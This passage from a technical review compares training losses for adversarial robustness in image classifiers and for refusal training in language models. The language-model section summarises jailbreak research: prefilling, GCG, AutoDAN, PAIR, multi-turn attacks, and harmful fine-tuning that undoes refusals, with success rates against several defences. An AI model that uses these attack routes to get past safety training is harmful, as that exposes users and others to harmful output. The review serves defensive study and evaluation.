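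Certified training substantially lowers clean accuracy. MTL-IBP scores about 10 points below adversarial training at 2/255 and 24 points below it at 8/255. The table's adversarial baseline at 8/255 is weak, so the comparison is weak evidence that certified training loses no accuracy under attack. De Palma trained the same architecture adversarially to 78.16% clean accuracy and 41.62% under AutoAttack.

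Newer losses have mainly recovered clean accuracy. At 8/255, MTL-IBP certifies 13 more images out of 10,000 than plain IBP, which is less than the variation between repeated training runs. Six certified training methods all failed on the same 5,206 test images, compared with the 766 expected if their failures were independent.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned each method to find the best certified accuracy at every level of clean accuracy. At 2/255, SABR reached 80.15% clean and 64.44% certified accuracy. The older CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% and 60.94%, far above its earlier results. At 8/255 the methods performed similarly, and Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress there had stalled.

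They also criticised the field's habit of choosing settings by their results on the test pictures. When they chose the settings using held-out training pictures instead, every method did worse at 2/255. Each proof remains valid, but the published percentages overstate how well the methods work on new pictures.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies so far for networks of this kind. It replaces the adversarial part of MTL-IBP with a KL divergence that pulls the network's output on altered pictures towards an adversarially trained teacher's output on clean ones. At 2/255, the network had 79.21% clean accuracy, 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.08% certified accuracy. At 8/255, the figures were 53.69%, 36.69% and 35.84%. The gain at 8/255 is too small to mean much. De Palma also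 used a teacher but matched internal features. He repeated each experiment six times and found no clear change in certified accuracy at 8/255, though clean accuracy rose by one point.

### What a proof covers

Gradient masking cannot inflate certified accuracy, because a proof does not depend on whether an attack fails. Multiplying every logit by 100 can stop PGD, but it also multiplies the bounds by 100, so the cat's worst-case lead keeps the same sign. A jagged loss surface can keep an attack from finding the inputs with the highest loss, but the bounds hold for every permitted input, including those the attack missed. If the bounds are too loose or the verifier runs out of time, the picture counts as a failure. On the pictures tested, the true robust accuracy therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

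For some networks, the verified bound is very close to the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a verified bound of 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. No future attack can push the accuracy below the verified figure, so only 0.64 points remain uncertain. In Mao's comparison, the gap was similarly small for plain IBP on MNIST at a limit of 0.3, with 93.80% certified accuracy and 94.30% under attack. On this easier task, clean accuracy was also only slightly lower with certified training, at 98.54% compared with 99.43% for adversarial training.

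The guarantee holds only for the stated set of changes. A proof for changes of up to 2/255 does not cover changes of up to 3/255, or a rotated picture whose pixel values change by more than the limit. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption and found that certified training helped with many of them but did worse than ordinary training when the brightness changed. For a new picture without a label, a verifier can prove that the network's answer stays the same within the limit, but not that the answer is right.

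### Whether the best results need a special architecture

At 2/255, the networks above are ordinary convolutional networks with ReLUs. Certified training changes only how developers set the weights, though it relies on a special initialisation and batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales internal signals.

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255. Its architecture ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value, so a prediction is safe if the correct class leads by more than 2ε, and no verifier has to search through cases. SortNet reaches 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy, compared with 35.84% and 53.69% for Melis's network. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%, about eight points lower than that of Melis's network. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at the larger perturbation size.

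Larger images remain difficult for both approaches. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with a perturbation limit of only 1/255, SortNet certified 9.54% of images. De Palma's networks, trained with a teacher, averaged 14.12% certified accuracy and 28.62% clean accuracy.

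## Changed fine-tuning losses for refusals in language models

Certified training needs an exact definition of what an attacker may change, such as a limit on each pixel value. An attacker can reword a request to a language model in any way, so developers who want the model to refuse harmful requests have to rely on training and testing instead. Several groups have changed the loss for this training. As with images, the first tests showed large gains, but later attacks removed much of them.

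### Next-token cross-entropy and refusals

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, so in effect it is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes that runs again for each new token. For a prompt x and a response y, the standard loss adds up the cross-entropy at every position:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

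Developers use this loss to pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, and again for fine-tuning, a much shorter stage that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining is too expensive to repeat for every new defence, but fine-tuning can take minutes or hours. A new fine-tuning loss therefore suits anyone who has to start from a finished network. It also suits companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, because these companies can still choose the loss.

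The counterpart of robust accuracy is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with under attack. A lower rate is better, and a stronger attack may raise it. The counterparts of clean accuracy are general ability, such as skill at mathematics, and how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Wrongful refusals are measured because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

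### Holding the first few tokens in place

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly changes how a response begins. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot".

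The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training can therefore make a harmful response very unlikely by suppressing only its first token, even if the remaining tokens would be very likely once the first was produced. Attacks that got past the opening of the response made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 42% to 57% of requests.

Fine-tuning can also undo the refusals quickly. Six weight updates on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first few tokens changed most. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a loss that resists changes at those positions:

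L = −Σ (2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · log[p(y_t)/p₀(y_t)])

Here p is the model's current probability for the token, p₀ is the original model's, and σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). The constant β_t sets the strength of the constraint at position t. The gradient is the same as for cross-entropy, multiplied by a weight:

w_t = 2σ(β_t · log[p₀(y_t)/p(y_t)])

At the start p equals p₀, so the weight is 1. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the weight falls to 0.0002 with β_t = 2, and training almost stops raising the probability. With β_t = 0.1 the weight is still 0.77. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The extra computation is a forward pass through the original model for each training text.

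The table gives the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning on six kinds of data. Before fine-tuning, it was below 2% for both models.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B: standard loss | Llama-2-7B: constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B: standard loss | Gemma-1.1-7B: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| An "absolutely obedient" persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
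| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The constraint cost little on the three harmless tasks. The largest loss was in mathematics on Llama-2, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

The weight w_t can become very small but never negative, so the loss never pushes a token's probability back towards its original value. On a harmful example, the loss is still lowest when the model reproduces the example exactly, so more training should weaken the protection. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is about the wider problem of defences against malicious fine-tuning eroding as training continues.

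Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the constrained loss under harder conditions in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, including 500 harmful ones, five times as many as Qi and colleagues had used. They then measured compliance with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Across six combinations of model and task, attack success rates were 34.5% to 80% with the constrained loss, compared with 77% to 95% with the standard loss. On Qwen2.5-7B, the constrained loss also cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning on mathematics. Accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 81.7% with the standard loss and 56.6% before fine-tuning. But on two other models, the constrained loss gave slightly higher accuracy than the standard loss.

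Wang and colleagues proposed choosing the protected tokens by what they are instead of where they stand. They picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most on harmful requests, among them "cannot" and "but". Their loss adds a penalty to cross-entropy:

L = CE + 3 · KL(p_ref ‖ p)

Both distributions cover only those 50 tokens. The distribution p_ref comes from the original model, with extra weight on the tokens that safety training had raised most. With this loss, HarmBench success rates were between 0% and 29.5%, and accuracy in mathematics on Qwen2.5-7B was 80.9%.

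Most of that gain came from how they computed p_ref. In one experiment, the success rate was 73.0% with a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary, 69.0% when the penalty was restricted to the 50 tokens, and 51.5% when those tokens were also weighted. It fell to 10.5% when the original model computed part of the reference without the user's request. A harmful training example can make even the original model less likely to refuse, which makes that model a poor reference.

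### Combining refusal with unlearning

Another common way to teach refusals is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Meta used for Llama 3. It trains on pairs of responses to the same request, here a refusal r and a harmful response h:

L = −log σ(β · log[p(r)/p₀(r)] − β · log[p(h)/p₀(h)])

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, objected that this loss rewards only the gap between the probabilities of the two responses. Suppose training halves the probability of the refusal and divides the probability of the harmful response by 100. With β = 0.5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the refusal has become less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may also be harmful.

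Their own loss, DOOR, treats the two responses separately:

L = −log p(r | x, start of h) − (2/β) · log σ(−β · log[p(h | x)/p₀(h | x)])

The first term is cross-entropy on a refusal that follows the opening words of a harmful response, so the model learns to stop partway. The second, an unlearning term, lowers the probability of the harmful response. Its gradient shrinks as that probability falls, because lowering the probability without limit would damage the model. The third is cross-entropy on ordinary instructions, which has 80% of the total weight and helps preserve general ability.

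A variant called W-DOOR multiplies the cross-entropy at each token of the refusal by

[p*(y_t)/p₀(y_t)]^(1/τ)

where p* comes from a model already trained for safety, for example with DPO. With τ = 5, a token that the safer model makes 32 times as likely gets a weight of 2. Words such as "cannot", which turn a response into a refusal, therefore tend to count for more.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. Prefilling attacks control the opening of the response, GCG and AutoDAN automatically search for effective prompts, and multi-turn attacks take place over several turns of a conversation. HellaSwag tests common sense. Circuit breakers, in the last row, use a loss on the network's internal representations.

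| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 57.7% |
| Cross-entropy on mid-response refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% | 57.4% |

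W-DOOR lowered the success of prefilling attacks by 51.3 points, but ordinary cross-entropy on refusals placed partway through harmful responses lowered it by 47.6, so most of the gain came from the new training data. Qi and colleagues had found the same on Llama-2, where training on 256 such examples cut the success of prefilling attacks from between 42% and 57% to below 5%. The changed loss helped more against GCG and AutoDAN. It did little against multi-turn attacks on this model, though W-DOOR lowered their success from 55.4% to 34.7% on the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

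The effect on wrongful refusals is hard to judge. XSTest is a collection of requests that sound dangerous, of which 250 are harmless and 200 are harmful. Zhao and colleagues report a refusal rate on it of 40.9% for the original Llama-3-8B, 40.7% with DOOR and 44.0% with W-DOOR. These figures probably cover both kinds of request. If so, a model that refused every harmful request and no harmless ones would score 44.4%, so the increase with W-DOOR could be an improvement.

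Training ran for ten passes through the data, but most of the robustness came in the first pass. The training order may matter too. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged curriculum suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. The suppression was 2.7 times as strong between token positions 20 and 100, so the effect extended well beyond the opening words.

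### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, applied the loss inside the network. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers that represents it. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a harmful response depends on certain representations, whatever prompt led to it. If training disrupts those representations, the model should be unable to continue. Their loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original:

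L = c₁ · max(0, cos[r₀(h), r(h)]) + c₂ · ‖r(b) − r₀(b)‖

Here r₀ and r are the old and new representations, h is a harmful text and b a harmless one. The cosine is 1 if two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the old representation is (3, 4), stretching it to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 1, while turning it to (4, −3) brings it to 0, so the network can't lower the first term just by rescaling its representations. The second term keeps the representations of harmless texts where they were. During training, c₁ falls to half its starting value, and c₂ rises from zero to that same value.

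Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Zou and colleagues tested two models on HarmBench, both without an attack and under nine attacks. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, and wrongful refusals on 500 harmless requests from real users. The adversarially trained model in the table was trained with R2D2, an earlier method that searches for adversarial text during training.

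| Model | Average attack success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | 31.7% | 6.00 | 10.6% |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 6.2% |

The most effective attack on the protected Mistral model succeeded on 23.3% of requests, which is higher than the averages. Like the centre losses for image classifiers, this loss does not limit how far an attacker can move the representations.

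Later tests found much higher attack success rates. Zhao found that prefilling attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time against circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, while Zou and colleagues had measured 3.3% with different requests and a different version of the attack. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached 100% with attacks on the model's internal input, for which Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% and 15.7%. An adaptive attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reached 100% on HarmBench.

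Gray Swan AI, where Zou and several colleagues worked, used this loss in Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other controls on representations. Cygnet's average attack success rate in the original tests was 0.8%, and its MT-Bench score rose to 8.21.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

The losses of Qi, Zhao and Zou all use fixed training texts. Adversarial training instead searches for new attacks as the model changes, using the same min-max objective as for images. Searching through text is slow because a token can't change by a small amount. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training on text as often impractical for this reason.

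Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the problem by changing embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens. For each harmful request x, ten gradient steps find a small change δ to the embeddings that makes a harmful response h more likely. The first of their two methods, CAT, then minimises

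L = −log p(r | x + δ) + log p(h | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

The first two terms favour the refusal r over h on the altered request. The last term is cross-entropy on an ordinary request x′ with a good response y′. Their other method, CAPO, leaves out the ordinary requests and uses a preference loss with a fixed target:

L = (log[p(r | x + δ)/p₀(r | x)] − log[p(h | x + δ)/p₀(h | x)] − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the target gap is 2. Widening the gap beyond that raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting far from the original. The altered embeddings usually don't match any real text, so either method helps only if the robustness carries over to attacks written in words.

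It carried over in the first tests, which used 40 HarmBench requests. PAIR is an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. These requests, such as "Tell me a story", were all worded in the style of the harmful ones.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
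| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |

The altered embeddings were essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with the same preference loss on unaltered requests, GCG's success rate changed by only one request out of 40 (2.5 percentage points), falling on Gemma and rising on Phi-3. CAPO needed about 553,000 passes through the network in total, 299 times fewer than R2D2.

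*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why training on altered embeddings helps against attacks in text. For simplified transformers, it derives a bound on the error under attack that falls as the permitted change to the embeddings grows.

An attack with no limit on changes to the embeddings broke all of Xhonneux and colleagues' models, though they had not claimed robustness to unlimited changes. Schwinn's 100% success rate against circuit breakers also came from an unlimited attack on embeddings. It refutes the original claim about such attacks but doesn't show how well the model resists text attacks.

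*MixAT* (2025) retested embedding-space training and counted a request as a failure if any of several text attacks succeeded. It also introduced a method that rewords the harmful request persuasively and then alters the embeddings of the reworded request. The table gives the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one attack worked, and the share of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

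| Training | Zephyr-7B: any attack | Zephyr-7B: harmless answered | Zephyr-7B: training cost | Llama-3-8B: any attack | Llama-3-8B: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 98.8% | – | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 | – | – |
| CAT, retrained | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 | 25.0% | 40.0% |

On Llama-3-8B, CAT lowered the worst-case success rate by only 7.5 points, and the model refused about half of the harmless requests. MixAT made both models far more robust than CAT did, but Llama-3-8B refused even more harmless requests. Both defences had a much smaller effect on general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-8B scored 60.8% without a defence, 58.0% with CAT and 59.1% with MixAT.

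The losses in MixAT follow earlier work, so its advantage over CAT comes mainly from the training inputs. These inputs also need to be updated as the model changes during training. When the researchers generated all the adversarial examples in advance on the original Llama-3-8B, the worst-case attack success rate rose from 25% to 52.5%.

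## How much the loss contributes beside architecture and data

In the language-model experiments, new training texts often helped more than the new loss. Image classifiers allow a cleaner comparison because researchers have trained the same network many times, each time changing only the loss, the network's size, its activation function or its training images.

### One change at a time

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks. Their baseline was a wide residual network with 28 layers and width factor 10, trained on CIFAR-10 with plain ten-step adversarial training and early stopping. They tested it with two of AutoAttack's attacks and a third, targeted attack. On two published networks, this combination gave robust accuracy within 0.1 points of full AutoAttack. The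 table gives robust accuracy at 8/255, first with only CIFAR-10's training images and then with 500,000 extra images.

| Change from the starting point | CIFAR-10 only | With extra pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| TRADES loss | 51.91% (+1.1) | 59.45% (+1.0) |
| MART loss | 51.93% (+1.1) | 58.25% (−0.2) |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | 51.40% (+0.6) | 59.54% (+1.1) |
| Running average of the weights | 52.10% (+1.3) | 59.14% (+0.7) |
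| 46 layers and width 20 | 53.24% (+2.4) | 61.14% (+2.7) |

The extra images alone added 7.6 points, about seven times as much as either loss. Ten repeats of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so a one-point gain is probably real, but MART's 0.2-point drop could be chance.

These changes differ greatly in scale, however. The extra pictures made the training set eleven times as large, and the bigger network has roughly seven times as many weights. TRADES adds one pass to the eleven that each batch already takes, so it gained 1.1 points with about 9% more computation. Raising the number of attack steps in training from 10 to 16 gained 0.5 points with about 55% more. TRADES is therefore an efficient change, though averaging the weights adds almost no computation and gained slightly more on CIFAR-10 alone.

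Gowal and colleagues nearly matched TRADES with a simpler adjustment. They kept the plain loss but trained against perturbations of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255, which raised robust accuracy at 8/255 to 51.81%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than with TRADES. With the extra images, TRADES was still 0.7 points ahead of this adjustment.

Gowal and colleagues also tried a training attack that maximises a wrong class's lead over the correct one instead of cross-entropy, a change that Robey and colleagues later argued for. Training with this attack gave 54.72% accuracy under a 40-step attack on the same quantity, but 48.79% under the stronger tests, two points below plain adversarial training. With extra images, it was three points below. Robey's version runs a separate attack towards each wrong class, which may avoid the problem but takes about nine times as much computation.

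Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, TRADES scored highest, at 52.76%, when its attack maximised cross-entropy. With the extra pictures, the same combination scored half a percentage point lower than ordinary TRADES. The ranking of losses this close together can therefore change with the training set.

### Weight decay and other settings

In their study of training tricks, Pang and colleagues listed the settings used in 21 published versions of adversarial training. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, training lasted from 30 to 300 passes through the data, and the papers used three values of weight decay. TRADES used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for the plain loss.

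To separate the effect of the loss from the effect of this setting, Pang and colleagues trained networks with each loss at both values. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for 34-layer networks.

| Loss | Width 10, decay 0.0002 | Width 10, decay 0.0005 | Width 20, decay 0.0002 | Width 20, decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 48.72% | 52.19% | 49.03% | 53.26% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% | 51.18% | 54.22% |
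| Gain from TRADES | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

When each loss uses its own published setting, the plain loss leads TRADES by 1.3 points on the narrower network. With the same settings for both, TRADES always leads, but by less once the weight decay is right. Other routine choices matter as much. Replacing the usual optimiser with Adam lowered a ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 4.5 points, and changing the learning-rate schedule lowered that of Gowal's network by 3.3 points.

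Weight decay is awkward to classify, because it is usually a term in the loss. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) writes it as

L = CE + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where w are the network's weights and λ is the setting that Pang varied. Gowal and colleagues found that removing the term cost about five points. By its formula, then, the most valuable addition to the adversarial loss in these experiments is one that no paper would present as a defence. Undefended networks use it too and remain completely vulnerable. It helps here by limiting overfitting, which is a greater problem in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

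### Smooth activations in adversarial training

The largest effect of a small architectural change comes from Xie, Tan and colleagues' *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020). They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step adversarial examples at a limit of 4/255 and tested it with 200 steps of PGD. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised accuracy under attack from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%. A ReLU network three times as deep reached only 39.4% under attack.

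Their explanation is that the jump in ReLU's slope makes gradients less reliable, and adversarial training uses gradients both to find the adversarial example and to update the weights. They tested this by keeping ReLU in the forward pass and using the slope of a smooth function, a version of Softplus, only when computing gradients.

| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean | Under attack |
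|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| In both, with the smooth function in the network too | about the same | 38.7% |

The first four networks are ordinary ReLU networks once training ends, so more than two thirds of this function's benefit came without changing the deployed architecture or the loss.

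Most other experiments found much smaller gains. Gowal found a gain of 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 alone, and Softplus added about half a point on Pang's larger networks. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the same change from ReLU to SiLU added 1.8 points with three-step training. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues themselves found that Softplus added 2.3 points to a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack but that SiLU made it significantly less robust. One-step training may exaggerate the benefit, since a better gradient matters more when the attack takes only one step. But adding a second attack step improved Xie's ReLU network by only 0.6 points, so this can't be the whole explanation.

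Xie and colleagues got their best result by also switching to a much larger architecture, EfficientNet-L1, which scored 82.2% on clean ImageNet pictures and 58.6% under attack. Qin's linearity penalty had reached 72.7% and 47.0% on a ResNet-152. The 11.6-point gap in accuracy under attack doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the two training methods differ in other ways and were tested against different attacks, but no change of loss has produced a similar gain on ImageNet.

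### Extra photographs

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to score and label the unlabelled pictures, and picked 50,000 for each class. Training on these 500,000 pictures and CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss gave 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. The original TRADES network, trained without the extra pictures, had 53.08%, although it had 34 layers and Carmon's had 28. In Gowal's comparison, with the architecture fixed, the same pictures added 7.5 points to TRADES.

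Carmon and colleagues also trained on the enlarged set without an adversarial loss, which improved clean accuracy by 0.4 points but left the network open to attack. The 7.5 points therefore came from the data and the loss together. Ordinary cross-entropy leaves robust accuracy near zero, and plain adversarial training brings it to about 50%. So if adversarial training counts as a change of loss, the loss accounts for about the first 50 points and the data for most of the gains beyond that.

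Adding more pictures does not always help. Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection with a different classifier and got 57.29% with 200,000 extra pictures, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. Pictures are added in descending order of the classifier's score, so later ones are less likely to show any of the ten classes.

### Generated pictures

A diffusion model avoids this shortage because it can produce as many pictures as the developer wants. It is a network that turns random noise into a picture through a series of small corrections. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used one trained only on CIFAR-10, so the process used no outside photographs.

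Wang and colleagues kept almost the whole procedure of an earlier study but replaced its diffusion model with a newer one. With a million generated images, 28 layers and the same number of training passes, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.73% to 63.96%. People can't tell the two models' images apart, yet switching models raised accuracy more than most changes of loss do. With 50 million images and a 70-layer network, accuracy reached 70.69%. The generated images also eliminated robust overfitting, which early stopping had only limited.

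How much generated data helps depends on what the diffusion model was trained on. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.56% without generated images, 23.40% with a million images from a model trained only on Tiny ImageNet, and 31.30% with images from a model trained on the full ImageNet. A developer with a small, specialised dataset and no larger related one might therefore gain only a percentage point or two, about as much as from a better loss.

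### How far scaling goes

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount of generated data. In its basic form, their law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss on test pictures, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the results, with adjustments for the quality of the pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not.

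According to the law, Wang's network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Using the same total computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network on more pictures, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.59%. Their largest network, with 94 layers, reached 73.71%. The law also predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, and that approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

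Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the 94-layer network and often failed to name the original class too. Assuming people would recognise all the other pictures, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. Some attacked pictures clearly showed an object of the wrong class. A larger, independent panel might give a different figure, but the 8/255 limit does seem to let an attacker change what some of these tiny pictures show.

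The law was fitted only to networks trained using TRADES with the same weight and the same mild label smoothing, so it can't predict whether a network would learn more from each picture with a different loss. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that further progress needs more efficient training methods and better architectures, because scaling alone now takes too much compute. This is also a reason to keep working on losses.

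### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 networks that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none published after 2024. The leader is MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. It takes Bartoldson's trained network and zeroes small deviations of the internal signals from their average, so the underlying loss is still TRADES. The table traces TRADES from 2019 to the current leader.

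| Network | Loss | Extra training pictures | Layers, width | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | TRADES | None | 34, 10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | TRADES | 500,000 photographs | 28, 10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | TRADES | 500,000 photographs | 70, 16 | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | TRADES | 50 million generated | 70, 16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
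| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | TRADES, label smoothing | 300 million generated | 94, 16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | As above | As above | 94, 16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

More data, larger networks, longer training and smaller additions such as weight averaging raised robust accuracy by 22 points with no change in the main loss. Redesigning the architecture without enlarging it helped less. Peng and colleagues modified Wang's wide residual network and raised its robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07%. A newer loss, the decoupled KL loss of Cui and colleagues, made a similarly small difference. A 28-layer network trained with it reached about 67.7%, compared with 67.31% for Wang's TRADES network of the same size.

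Clean accuracy rose too, by almost nine points. Bunzel puts undefended wide residual networks at about 95% to 96%, so the gap between them and the leading defended networks has shrunk from around eleven points to around two. No training loss has recovered nearly as much, which supports the view that the trade-off comes largely from a shortage of training data. The leaders are exceptional, though, as the gap averaged 7.6 points over all the CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel could match with an undefended one of the same or similar architecture.

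### Time and memory

The table compares each change with ordinary training of the same network. The training figures combine published measurements with counts of forward and backward passes.

| Change | Training computation | Inference time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New loss on clean pictures | About the same | Same | Same |
| Gradient penalty | About 2.5 times | Same | More during training |
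| "Free" adversarial training | About the same per update | Same | About the same |
| One-step adversarial training | 1.5 to 2 times | Same | About the same |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 9 to 11 times | Same | About the same |
| TRADES, ten steps | 9 to 12 times | Same | Up to double in the weight update |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| Generated pictures | Same per pass, but many more passes | Same | Storage for the pictures |
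| 70 layers, width 16, instead of 28 and 10 | About 7 times | About 7 times | 267 million weights instead of 36 million |
| Cleaning inputs with a diffusion model | A diffusion model to train | Tens of times | A second network |

Bartoldson estimates that ten-step training multiplies compute by nine, which is less than a count of passes suggests. This is probably because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, while a weight update also needs them for the weights.

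Wang and colleagues drew most of their training pictures from a generated set but still showed the network 50,000 pictures per pass, so the generated pictures didn't make each pass slower. But they trained their best network for 2,000 passes, compared with 200 for Gowal's starting point, and the 50 million pictures had to be generated first.

Forms of adversarial training that use less compute produce models that are several points less robust. Pang and colleagues trained the same 34-layer architecture in three ways. The second column is the number of passes through the data multiplied by the number of forward and backward passes for each batch.

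| Training | Total passes | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 1,210 | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| "Free", each batch used four times | 96 | 88.17% | 45.66% |
| One step, random start | 30 | 82.93% | 44.06% |

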